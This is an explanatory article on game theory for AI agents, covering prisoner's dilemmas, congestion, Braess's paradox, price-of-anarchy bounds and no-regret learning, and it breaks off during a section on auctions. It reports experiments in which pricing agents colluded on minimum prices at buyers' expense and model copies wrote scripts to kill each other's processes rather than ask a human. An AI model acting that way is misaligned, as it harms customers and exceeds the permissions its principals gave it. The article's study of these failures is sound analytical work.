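# Harmful equilibria among individually rational AI agents and the price of anarchy

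## How can agents that each do their job well produce a bad result together?

AI agents increasingly set prices, place bids, book tables and compete for computing time on behalf of people and firms, and what each agent achieves depends on what the others do. Each agent can follow its instructions faithfully and skilfully while together they reach a result that is worse than another available one, either for everyone they work for or for people outside the arrangement. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, has dealt with such outcomes since about 1950. The usual measure of the damage is the price of anarchy, which compares the worst stable outcome with the best possible one. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, expect the problem to grow as more people hand tasks to assistants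 built on language models.

### Two firms and one job queue

Suppose two firms rent time on the same computing cluster, and each uses an AI agent to get its jobs through. An agent can hold back, sending requests at a moderate rate, or flood the queue. If both hold back, each firm finishes work worth 2 (in thousands of dollars a day, say). If only one agent floods, its firm gets 3 and the other firm gets nothing. If both flood, the cluster spends much of its time turning requests away and each firm gets 1. In the table, the first number in each cell is the amount the first agent's firm gets.

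| | Second agent holds back | Second agent floods |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First agent floods** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first agent does not know what the second will do, so it considers both possibilities. If the second agent holds back, flooding brings 3 and holding back brings 2. If the second agent floods, flooding brings 1 and holding back brings 0. Flooding is better by 1 either way. The second agent faces the same payoffs, so both flood and each firm receives 1, although each would have received 2 if both had held back. Neither agent has made a mistake, because an agent that held back alone for the good of the cluster would have reduced its own firm's payoff from 1 to 0.

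This is a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play such a game a hundred times in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general form, in which each player ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as defecting alone (here 3), mutual cooperation (2), mutual defection (1), and cooperating alone (0). Each player needs to know only its own payoffs, and these may stand for any goal, so agents working for two charities with different aims could face the same dilemma as agents working for two profit-seeking firms.

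An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) was similar to the queue story. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon began polling the system 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic attributes this largely to similarity, since copies of one model in the same situation tend to do the same thing at the same moment. The run therefore shows crowding, but it doesn't establish that a single agent would have lost by slowing down, which a true dilemma requires.

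### Games, principals and equilibria

The standard definitions come from Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*. A game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of strategies. A strategy can be a single action, a random choice among actions, or, where play goes on for many rounds, a full plan of what to do after anything the others might have done. A player's best response is the strategy that gives it the highest payoff while the strategies of the others stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which every player's strategy is a best response to the rest. In symbols, the combination *s* is an equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every alternative strategy *t* open to that player,

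*u*ᵢ(*s*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s* with *t* in place of *i*'s own strategy),

where *u*ᵢ is the payoff of player *i*. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise. The theorem promises nothing about quality. In the queue game the only equilibrium is for both agents to flood, and that cell has the lowest total in the table.

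An AI agent acts for a principal, the person or firm whose goal it is meant to serve, and the principal is the one who gains or loses. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models this as two games with the same actions, one with the payoffs that the agents pursue and one with the payoffs that the principals receive. In this discussion, an agent is individually rational when it chooses what best serves its own principal given what the others do. Economists who design markets also use "individually rational" to mean that taking part leaves everyone at least as well off as staying out. In the queue example, if a firm that stays off the cluster earns 0, mutual restraint easily meets the economists' definition but not the one used here, because neither agent is choosing its best response.

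The agents' good choices add up to a bad result because of externalities, which are costs or benefits that a choice puts on others and that the chooser does not count. Helbling (2017), in *Externalities*, uses the example of a polluter who weighs its own costs and profits but not its neighbours' health care bills and lost tourism, and so produces too much. In the queue game, flooding always adds 1 to the agent's own firm and takes 2 from the other firm, but the agent counts only the gain to its own firm.

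Social welfare is the total benefit to everyone counted. Here it is 4 if both agents hold back, 3 if one floods, and 2 if both do. Sourbut and colleagues use the average instead, which ranks the outcomes of a given game in the same order. Anyone calculating social welfare has to choose whom to count and state that choice. This table leaves out the two firms' customers.

### Congestion, arms races and collusion

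In congestion, as in the queue, agents crowd something they share, and their own principals bear the loss. Sourbut and colleagues give an example with two self-driving cars. The autobahn is worth 6 to a car and the beachfront road 2, but if both cars take the same road, each loses 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. A car does better on the autobahn whether the other car is on the autobahn (3 against 2) or the beachfront (6 against 0), so both take the autobahn and get 3 each, a total of 6. Splitting up would give a total of 8, but the car on the beachfront would get only 2, so its passenger would object unless the two took turns or one paid the other. Unlike in the example of the two firms, then, a low total at equilibrium does not always mean that some other single outcome would be better for everyone.

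*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later where to eat. This is slightly more convenient for the user, but if every assistant did it, nobody could book a table. If only one assistant refrained, its user would be no better off.

In an arms race, agents put effort into getting ahead of one another, and their efforts cancel out. This can happen even when they share no limited resource. Suppose two agents compete for a contract worth 4, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total spending on bids. If the rival spends 1, an agent that spends *x* earns its principal 4*x*/(1 + *x*) − *x* on average, which is largest at *x* = 1. So both spend 1, each wins half the time, and each principal nets 1 on average. If both spent 0.1 instead, each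 would still win half the time, but each principal would net 1.9 on average.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes how this problem can begin before the agents meet. A person who sends a delegate to bargain often benefits from choosing one who is less desperate for a deal. Human delegates limit how far this can go, but a principal could in theory choose an AI agent's preferences almost freely. If both sides choose stubborn agents, the advantage disappears and some worthwhile deals fail, which Hadfield and Koh call a "race to the bottom". This possibility is theoretical, not an experimental finding, but it suggests that choosing an agent can itself be a strategic decision.

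Collusion between pricing agents hurts customers rather than the firms that use the agents. If the two agents set prices for rival sellers of the same product, "hold back" in the table means keeping the price high and "flood" means undercutting. In a single round, both agents undercut, so the sellers get 1 each and their customers pay competitive prices. Customers therefore benefit from the same incentive that hurt the firms in the queue.

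The harm arises when the same agents meet repeatedly, because a strategy can then depend on what the rival did earlier. One such strategy is to keep the price high until the rival undercuts, then undercut forever. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash observed in comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment that this is an equilibrium strategy when the game has no fixed last round. Let *d* be the probability of a further round. If both agents follow the strategy, each expects to earn 2 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + …, or 2/(1 − *d*). An agent that undercuts now earns 3 at once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Undercutting is therefore no more profitable as long as *d* is at least one half. The sellers then earn 2 a round instead of 1, at the buyers' expense. Buyers usually lose more than the sellers gain, because the higher price also turns away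 some people who would have bought at the lower one. Permanent undercutting is also an equilibrium, so repetition makes collusion possible but not certain.

Anthropic's pricing experiments had this repeated form. Three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs each tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, although competing sellers of the same product also end up at matching prices, and the two cases differ in how high the price is. Researchers disagree about whether learning agents keep prices high through threats of the kind just described.

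Hammond and colleagues divide the field somewhat differently. They use "conflict" for both congestion and arms races, and for any outcome among agents with differing goals that could be changed to make someone better off without making anyone worse off, whether or not it is an equilibrium. They reserve "collusion" for cooperation that society does not want.

### Telling an equilibrium harm from a fault

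A bad result among AI agents is an equilibrium harm only if no agent could have served its principal better by changing its own strategy while the others kept theirs. If some agent could have, that agent is where to look for a fix. Otherwise, replacing or retraining a single agent to serve its principal better won't change the result. When agents interact repeatedly, the test applies to an agent's whole strategy rather than to one day's action. A colluding agent that undercuts the others today earns more today, but the test also counts what it loses in the price war that follows.

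A bad result caused by a faulty agent is not a case of agents each doing their job well. Hammond and colleagues recall that in 2011 two simple pricing bots on Amazon, each adjusting its price in response to the other, ended up offering a biology textbook for $24 million. Either seller would have done better with a sensible price ceiling, whatever the other bot did.

Some coordination failures are not equilibria. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without special training. The blocked road was not an equilibrium, because either car could have cleared it by pulling to the same side as the other. But agents can also settle together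 on an inferior convention, and that does count as an equilibrium harm. In one of Nash's examples, both players get 1 if they both choose the first option and 0 in every other case. Both choosing the second option is still an equilibrium because neither player gains by switching alone, though Nash notes that it is unstable.

An agent may also disobey its principal, as when a passenger wants the scenic beachfront but the car takes the autobahn because it values speed. Sourbut and colleagues call this a failure of control, as opposed to a failure of cooperation. The test uses the principal's payoff, here the passenger's, so it detects the disobedience even when the car does very well by its own standard. Good control of every agent is still not enough, since they prove that nearly all the achievable welfare can be lost even when each agent is perfectly aligned and plays its best response.

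A real case can combine a bad equilibrium with faults in the agents themselves. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of the same model each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first about the others. They took one another for saboteurs, and some wrote scripts that repeatedly killed their rivals' processes. Their efforts cancelled each other out, which looks like an arms race. But an agent might well have served its own principal better by stopping to ask a human about the contradictory orders, in which case the agents were partly at fault. The result also varied with the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

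Hammond and colleagues think that failures among agents with a common goal will tend to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents are also better at pursuing the incentives that cause them.

The test is hard to apply because it needs the payoffs of actions that nobody took. Sourbut and colleagues faced this difficulty when estimating how capable agents are from records of their play, and found it much easier to estimate whether two parties want the same thing. Today's agents also don't always fit the assumption of individual rationality. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) put language-model agents in a game where a group must share the cost of avoiding a collective loss. When scripted partners made every contribution a waste of money, no model chose the best response of contributing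 nothing, and two models kept paying after the outcome was decided. An equilibrium therefore doesn't reliably predict what a particular model will do, but it may be a better guide to where a market of such agents is heading. Willis and colleagues warn that competition may push deployed systems towards aggressive equilibria, and a firm that compares its agents' earnings has little reason to keep one that wastes money.

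## What is the price of anarchy and how is it calculated?

The equilibrium test shows where to look for a remedy, but not how much the agents' principals are losing. Drivers on a crowded road, for example, may each lose a few seconds or an hour. The price of anarchy measures this loss as the ratio of the total cost at the worst equilibrium to the lowest total cost the same agents could reach if someone coordinated them.

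Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) proposed the ratio in *Worst-case Equilibria* with the Internet in mind, where users and service providers act for themselves and no authority directs traffic to minimise total delay. Computer scientists already had similar ratios for the effects of limited computing power and incomplete information. The first compares the result of a fast approximate method with the result that unlimited computing power would give, and the second compares decisions made as information arrives with decisions made in full knowledge. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou wanted a ratio for the effect of a lack of coordination, which they called the coordination ratio. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, credit Papadimitriou with the name "price of anarchy".

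The original example has two agents, each with one unit of traffic to send, and two identical links. An agent's delay is the total traffic on the link it uses, and the system as a whole is judged by the load on the busier link. In one equilibrium, each agent tosses a coin to choose its link. Each then expects a delay of 3/2 on either link, so neither can gain by choosing differently. Half the time both agents choose the same link, which carries 2 units, and otherwise each link carries 1, so the expected load on the busier link is 3/2. A coordinator would put one agent on each link, for a load of 1, so the ratio is 3/2. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that the ratio is never higher on two identical links, however many agents share them.

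One agent on each link is also an equilibrium, and it wastes nothing. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou still used the worst equilibrium because they wanted to measure the loss when agents don't coordinate, and without coordination the agents can't select the good equilibrium. An upper limit on the loss in the worst equilibrium also applies to every other equilibrium, so there is no need to predict which one the agents will reach.

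### The definition for costs and for welfare

Let *c*ᵢ(*s*) be the cost to agent *i* when the agents play the combination of strategies *s*, and let *C*(*s*) be the sum of these costs over all agents. Then

price of anarchy = (largest *C*(*s*) among the equilibria) ÷ (smallest *C*(*s*) among all outcomes).

This number is at least 1, and a value of 1 means that every equilibrium is as good as the best outcome. Where agents receive benefits instead of paying costs, let *W*(*s*) be total welfare. The ratio becomes

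price of anarchy = (smallest *W*(*s*) among the equilibria) ÷ (largest *W*(*s*) among all outcomes),

which is at most 1 and gives the share of achievable welfare that survives. In the job-queue game the only equilibrium gives the two firms 2 in total and mutual restraint gives them 4, so the price of anarchy is 1/2. For the two cars that both take the autobahn it is 6/8, or 3/4. Some papers turn the welfare fraction upside down so that the price is always at least 1. Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, do this, and in their convention the queue game would have a price of 2.

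The price of stability compares the best equilibrium, rather than the worst, with the optimum. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004), in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, argue that it suits systems in which a protocol proposes an outcome that each user can accept or reject. The protocol's designer would propose the cheapest outcome that nobody wants to leave. In one of their examples, *k* users want to connect the same two points and can build either a link that costs 1 or a link that costs *k*, splitting the cost equally among those who use it. If everyone uses the expensive link, each pays 1. Switching alone to the cheap link would also cost 1, so nobody gains by switching and the group keeps paying *k* in total. If everyone uses the cheap link, each pays 1/*k* and again nobody gains by switching. The total is then 1, the lowest possible, so the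 price of anarchy is *k* and the price of stability is 1.

A wide gap between the two prices means a good equilibrium exists and a trusted recommendation might be enough to reach it. When the prices are equal and bad, as in the queue game with its single equilibrium, a recommendation does not help because the agents will not follow it.

### Pigou's two roads

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. A thousand drivers travel from one town to another, and each follows a navigation agent that picks the quickest route for its own driver. There is a wide road that always takes 1 minute and a narrow road that takes *x*/1000 minutes when *x* drivers use it, so the narrow road takes a full minute only when all of them use it.

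If at most 998 drivers are on the narrow road, a driver who switches from the wide road will share it with at most 998 others. The trip will then take at most 0.999 minutes instead of 1, so the driver's navigation agent switches. Switching continues until 999 or 1,000 drivers are on the narrow road, because the last driver's trip takes 1 minute on either road. With all 1,000 drivers on the narrow road, each trip takes 1 minute, no driver would save time by leaving, and the total is 1,000 minutes.

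For the best outcome, let a planner send *x* drivers down the narrow road and the rest down the wide one. The total is

*x* · (*x*/1000) + (1000 − *x*) · 1 = 750 + (*x* − 500)²/1000.

The squared term can't be negative, so the total is smallest when that term is zero, at *x* = 500. Half the drivers then take half a minute each and the other half take a minute each, for a total of 250 + 500 = 750 minutes. The price of anarchy is 1000/750, or 4/3.

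Nobody would be worse off under the planner's split than at the equilibrium. The 500 drivers on the wide road would still take one minute, and the 500 on the narrow road would save half a minute. But the split would not last, because any driver on the wide road could nearly halve the trip by switching. The navigation agents do not account for the externality, which is the delay each driver on the narrow road causes the others. The thousandth driver on that road gains nothing over taking the wide road, yet slows each of the other 999 by a thousandth of a minute, almost a full minute in total. A toll could charge drivers for this delay.

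The loss depends heavily on how sharply the road slows down as traffic increases. Suppose the narrow road takes (*x*/1000)¹⁰ minutes, so it stays fast until it is nearly full and then clogs. At equilibrium, everyone still takes it, for a total of 1,000 minutes. A planner would send about 787 drivers down the narrow road and cut the total to about 285 minutes, so the ratio is now 3.5. The ratio grows without limit as the exponent rises.

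### Braess's paradox

In Pigou's example, the agents use existing roads inefficiently. The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in a 1968 German paper, translated as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005), that building a new road can make every driver's trip longer. Traffic flows from *a* to *z* at a rate of 6, say six thousand cars an hour, and can go through either *b* or *c*. The times below are in minutes, and *x* is the flow on a given road.

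| Road | Minutes at flow *x* | Without the new road | With the new road |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* to *b* | 10*x* | flow 3, 30 min | flow 4, 40 min |
| *b* to *z* | 50 + *x* | flow 3, 53 min | flow 2, 52 min |
| *a* to *c* | 50 + *x* | flow 3, 53 min | flow 2, 52 min |
| *c* to *z* | 10*x* | flow 3, 30 min | flow 4, 40 min |
| *b* to *c* (new) | 10 + *x* | – | flow 2, 12 min |

Without the road from *b* to *c*, traffic splits evenly between the two routes and every trip takes 83 minutes. When that road opens, the first driver to try the route *a*–*b*–*c*–*z* needs only 30 + 10 + 30 = 70 minutes. Others follow, crowding the two roads whose travel times rise fastest with traffic. Drivers stop switching when each of the three routes carries a flow of 2. The new route then takes 40 + 12 + 40 = 92 minutes, and each old route takes 40 + 52 = 92 minutes. Every trip now takes 9 minutes longer than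 before the road opened, but a driver who goes back to an old route saves no time.

At this level of traffic, a planner with full control would leave the new road empty, so the best outcome is still 83 minutes per trip and the price of anarchy is 92/83, about 1.11. The result depends on the volume of traffic. At a flow of 2, everyone uses the new road and a trip takes 52 minutes instead of 61, while at a flow of 20 nobody uses it.

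Roughgarden and Tardos give a starker version with one unit of traffic. Each of the two routes has one road whose travel time equals the share of traffic on it and one that always takes 1. The traffic splits evenly, so each trip takes 3/2. A new connection that takes no time then draws everyone onto the two variable roads, and each trip takes 2. The ratio is again 4/3. They also point out that the same equilibrium arises when a network protocol, rather than a driver, computes the quickest route for each user. So giving a group of software agents an additional server or a faster channel can leave all their principals worse off, even if each agent uses it sensibly.

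### How large can the loss be?

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that 4/3, the value that turned up twice above, is the highest possible price of anarchy in any network where each road's travel time rises in a straight line with its traffic and each driver is a negligible part of the flow. Under these conditions, even a city with thousands of junctions can't have a higher price of anarchy than Pigou's two roads.

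The ratio can be higher when delays follow a curve. For any fixed exponent, as on the clogging road, it has a finite maximum, but that maximum rises with the exponent, so no single limit applies to all delay curves. Roughgarden and Tardos found that, however steeply delays rise, the total delay at equilibrium is at most what a perfect planner would incur with twice as much traffic. With the exponent of 10, a planner moving 2,000 drivers would need about 1,285 minutes in total, more than the 1,000 minutes that 1,000 uncoordinated drivers spend.

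Many systems of AI agents have a few large users instead of many tiny ones, and the limit is then higher. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games*, proved that with finitely many agents and linear delays the price of anarchy is at most 5/2, and that three agents are enough to reach it. Their example can be set up with six servers, A1, A2, A3, B1, B2 and B3, each of which takes as many minutes as it has agents. Each agent can run its job in one of two ways, and its delay is the sum of the times on the servers it uses.

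| | Short way | Long way |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | A1, B1 | A2, A3, B2 |
| **Agent 2** | A2, B2 | A1, A3, B3 |
| **Agent 3** | A3, B3 | A1, A2, B1 |

If all three agents go the short way, no server has more than one agent and each agent's cost is 2. If all three go the long way, every A server has two agents and every B server has one, so each agent's cost is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. If agent 1 alone then switches to the short way, it becomes the third agent on A1 and the second on B1, so its cost is 3 + 2 = 5. Agent 1 gains nothing by switching, so the long way is an equilibrium, at 2.5 times the cost of the best outcome.

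The limit is higher with few agents because each agent noticeably increases the delay it faces. When agent 1 considers a server, it has to count the delay its own arrival would add, which can deter it from a choice that would be better if the others moved too. In Pigou's example, by contrast, a single driver hardly affects the travel time.

In the six-server example, the short way is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria* (Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, 2005) showed that for linear delays in general, the price of stability never exceeds 1.6 and can reach 1.577. Good coordination could therefore remove much of the worst-case loss in these games, but not always all of it.

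All these limits apply to the sum of the agents' costs or, equivalently, to their average. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias measured the cost of the worst-off agent instead and found that the price of anarchy can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of agents. A system that is close to optimal on average can therefore still produce a very bad outcome for one principal.

### The smoothness proof

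Researchers proved many of these limits separately before *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) showed that a large share of the proofs follow one short pattern.

Let *s* be an equilibrium and let *o* be the best outcome. Imagine that agent *i* alone gives up its equilibrium strategy and does its part in the best outcome, while all the others stay as they are. Write *c*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) for the cost it would then have. Repeat the exercise for every agent, each time putting the previous one back where it was, and add up the costs. Roughgarden calls a game (λ, μ)-smooth if this sum obeys

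Σᵢ *c*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ≤ λ · *C*(*o*) + μ · *C*(*s*)

for every pair of outcomes *s* and *o*, whether or not *s* is an equilibrium. Roughly speaking, small values of λ and μ mean that the other agents' behaviour can do only limited damage to an agent that follows the good plan alone. The limit on the price of anarchy then takes three steps.

1. By definition, *C*(*s*) is the sum of the costs *c*ᵢ(*s*).
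2. Because *s* is an equilibrium, no agent gains by switching alone, so *c*ᵢ(*s*) ≤ *c*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) for each agent. Adding these up gives *C*(*s*) ≤ Σᵢ *c*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ).
3. By smoothness, the right-hand side is at most λ · *C*(*o*) + μ · *C*(*s*).

So *C*(*s*) ≤ λ · *C*(*o*) + μ · *C*(*s*). Moving the last term to the left gives (1 − μ) · *C*(*s*) ≤ λ · *C*(*o*), and if μ is below 1, dividing by 1 − μ gives

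*C*(*s*) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · *C*(*o*).

Since this holds for every equilibrium, the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ).

To use the result, someone has to find λ and μ for the game at hand. Take a server whose delay equals the number of agents on it. Suppose it has *z* agents at *s* and would have *y* agents in the best outcome. Each of those *y* agents, switching alone, would find at most *z* + 1 agents there including itself. Together they contribute at most *y*(*z* + 1) to the sum. The server's own contribution to total cost is *y*² in the best outcome and *z*² at *s*, because *z* agents each wait *z* minutes. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias noticed that for whole numbers

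*y*(*z* + 1) ≤ (5/3)*y*² + (1/3)*z*².

Adding this up over all servers shows that the game is smooth with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. The price of anarchy is therefore at most λ/(1 − μ) = (5/3) ÷ (2/3) = 5/2. The same values work for linear delays with a different slope or a fixed part that does not depend on traffic.

The six-server example shows why no better limit is possible. The two sides of the inequality are equal on every server. The A servers have *y* = 1 and *z* = 2, so the two sides are 3 and 5/3 + 4/3 = 3. The B servers have *y* = 1 and *z* = 1, so the two sides are 2 and 5/3 + 1/3 = 2.

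The same method gives the 4/3 limit when each driver is negligible. A driver who switches to a road then finds traffic of *z* there instead of *z* + 1, which accounts for the whole difference between 4/3 and 5/2. The sum therefore contains *yz*, which is at most *y*² + *z*²/4 because the difference is (*y* − *z*/2)², which is never negative. Hence λ = 1, μ = 1/4, and the limit is 1 ÷ (3/4) = 4/3.

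When outcomes are measured by benefits, the inequality is reversed. If the agents' payoffs from each switching alone always sum to at least λ · *W*(*o*) − μ · *W*(*s*), every equilibrium achieves at least λ/(1 + μ) of the best possible welfare. Roughgarden applies this to a family of games that includes competing firms choosing where to build facilities. In these games λ = μ = 1, so every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible welfare.

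Not every game has useful values of λ and μ. In some models, agents build the links of a network, and everyone's cost becomes infinite if the network is disconnected. If one agent switches to its part of a better plan while the others keep to the old one, it may disconnect the network, so no finite λ and μ work. Researchers have used other arguments to bound the loss at equilibrium in such games, but those bounds do not extend to learning agents in the way described next.

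### Agents that learn and never settle

The argument so far assumes that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, but Blum and colleagues doubt that they will. Finding an equilibrium can be computationally very hard even for a central planner, a game may have several equilibria that different agents prefer, and agents with limited information have no general reason to converge on any of them. Blum and colleagues therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one about each agent's past performance, measured by regret.

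An agent's external regret is its total cost over many rounds minus the total cost of the best single action, repeated in every round against the same moves by the others. Suppose an agent chooses between two servers for four hours. Server A takes 1, 3, 1 and 3 minutes in successive hours, and server B always takes 2. The agent picks B, A, B, A, which takes 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 10 minutes. Staying with either server throughout would have taken 8, so its regret is 2 minutes in total, or half a minute per hour. Picking A, B, A, B would have taken only 6, but this doesn't affect external regret, which compares the agent's choices only with fixed actions.

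An agent learns without regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero (or below) over time. Software can easily meet this standard, using methods that go back to James Hannan in the 1950s. One common type keeps a weight on each action, lowers the weights of actions that would have done badly in the last round, and picks the next action at random in proportion to the weights. It works whatever the other agents do. For standard methods, the upper bound on average regret falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds cut it to a tenth. The textbook chapter *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* shows how to adapt such methods to an agent that sees only the result of the action it took, such as a driver who never learns how long the other road would have taken.

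Roughgarden's proof carries over to such agents almost unchanged. Of the three steps above, only step 2 uses the equilibrium assumption, and only to rule out a switch from the agent's current strategy to *o*ᵢ. Because *o*ᵢ is the same whatever the other agents do, it is a fixed action, and regret already includes the comparison with it.

In round *t*, let *s*ᵗ be what the agents actually do, and let δᵢᵗ be the amount that agent *i* would have saved by playing *o*ᵢ in that round. The amount may be negative. Then agent *i*'s cost is *c*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ, *s*ᵗ₋ᵢ) + δᵢᵗ, and adding up over the agents and using smoothness gives

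*C*(*s*ᵗ) ≤ λ · *C*(*o*) + μ · *C*(*s*ᵗ) + Σᵢ δᵢᵗ.

Smoothness applies here because it holds for every outcome, including the disorderly ones that turn up while agents are learning. Rearranging as before and averaging over all rounds gives

average total cost ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · *C*(*o*) + 1/(1 − μ) · (sum of the averages of δᵢᵗ).

The average of δᵢᵗ is what agent *i* would have saved per round by always playing *o*ᵢ. This can't exceed its average regret, because regret is measured against the best fixed action and *o*ᵢ is one fixed action. If every agent's average regret goes to zero or below, the last term adds nothing in the long run and the earlier bound of λ/(1 − μ) still holds. Blum and colleagues had already proved results of this kind for several classes of games, and they call the worst ratio under no-regret play the price of total anarchy.

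The formula also gives a bound while agents still have some regret. With linear delays, the multiplier on regret is 1 ÷ (2/3), or 3/2. Suppose 100 agents share a set of servers, the best possible total delay is 200 minutes a round, and each agent has an average regret of 0.1 minutes, for a total regret of 10 minutes. The average total delay is then at most 2.5 × 200 + 1.5 × 10 = 515 minutes a round.

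Roughgarden gives an example in which agents have no regret and yet never play an equilibrium. Four agents each choose one of six servers, numbered 0 to 5, and each waits as many minutes as there are agents on its server. In any pure equilibrium, meaning one without random choices, the four use different servers and each waits 1 minute. Suppose instead that play cycles through all the outcomes in which the agents occupy exactly the three even-numbered servers or exactly the three odd-numbered ones, with two agents sharing one of the three. Each agent then waits 3/2 minutes on average. An agent that had stayed on server 0 throughout would also have averaged 3/2 minutes, with an average of 2 minutes in the even rounds and 1 minute in the odd ones. So no agent has any regret, although in every round either of the two agents sharing a server could have shortened its wait by moving to an empty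 one. The average cost is one and a half times the optimum, well below the limit of 5/2.

The extension fails for some limits not derived from a smoothness argument. Blum and colleagues studied Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's original problem, in which the system's cost is the load on the busiest link. No-regret agents do no worse than agents at equilibrium when there are two links, but with *n* links, the loss under no-regret play can grow at least as fast as the square root of *n*, while the loss at equilibrium grows about as fast as log *n* / log log *n*.

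### A separate test for the agents and for the game

The smoothness result lets an operator bound the total loss when learning agents share a system, without having to predict how they will all behave together. That prediction would be difficult and would change with every new agent or software update. The bound instead requires two things that are easier to establish, low regret for each agent and the values of λ and μ for the game.

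Low regret and smoothness require different evidence. One can estimate an agent's regret from logs if they show how its other options would have turned out. This is fairly easy when server loads are public. Smoothness depends on how delay changes with load, which the server operator can measure without knowing anything about the agents. The agents need not share a design or a developer, and nobody has to inspect their code. Roughgarden stresses that the limit applies whenever the agents' regret is low, whatever the reason.

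The guarantee also weakens only slightly when agents make small mistakes. If each agent's cost is at most 10% above what it could have achieved by switching alone, the limit for linear delays rises from 2.5 to about 2.9 under Roughgarden's formula. Blum and colleagues show that in several kinds of game the limit holds even if some participants behave arbitrarily or maliciously. In one of their examples, stalls compete for passing tourists, and any stall that learns without regret gets at least half of its fair share of the sales regardless of what the other stalls do. But they note that in other games a few disruptive players can make the result arbitrarily bad.

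A factor of 5/2 is still a weak guarantee for someone who pays for the servers. It is the worst case over all games with linear delays, so a particular system may do much better. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, also question how well such bounds describe real learning, because the worst equilibria are often unstable and agents can avoid regret while using clearly inferior actions.

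The guarantee is easiest to misread in pricing. If *W* counts only the sellers' profits, the best outcome is the monopoly price, and a price of anarchy close to 1 means that the sellers are doing nearly as well as a cartel. A ratio close to 1 is good for buyers only if *W* also counts their welfare. Regret calculations also hold rivals' past moves fixed. A seller's agent may therefore show regret for not undercutting a high price, even though undercutting would have started a price war. An agent that acts on regret alone would undercut anyway.

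## When does the price of anarchy overstate or understate the loss?

A market may lose much less than a worst-case bound on the price of anarchy allows, either because it lacks the features that make the worst game bad or because learning agents move away from its worst equilibrium. It may also lose much more if its agents overreact to one another and never get near an equilibrium.

### Auctions in which AI agents bid for prompts

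*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. The highest bidder pays its bid to the platform, answers, and collects a reward that depends on the quality of the answer. An agent's value for a prompt is the reward it expects minus its cost of answering. Welfare is the winner's value, which the winner and the platform share, so welfare is highest when the agent with the highest value wins.

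In this format, called a first-price auction, an agent that bids its full value gains nothing by winning, so agents shade their bids, or bid below their value. Suppose two bidders each have a value equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and one of them always bids half its value. Its bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1/2, so a rival bid of *b* in that range wins with probability 2*b*. A rival with value *v* earns (*v* − *b*) · 2*b* on average, which is largest at *b* = *v*/2. Both bidders therefore bid half their value in equilibrium, so the one with the higher value still wins and no welfare is lost.

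Welfare falls when bidders shade their bids by different amounts. *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient* (Jin and Lu, 2022) gives an example in which one bidder's value is always 1 and the other's is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The first bidder faces weak competition, so it can bid low. In one equilibrium, it bids randomly between 1/2 and 3/4, while the second bidder, when its value is 3/4, bids 2/3 and wins about 55% of the time.

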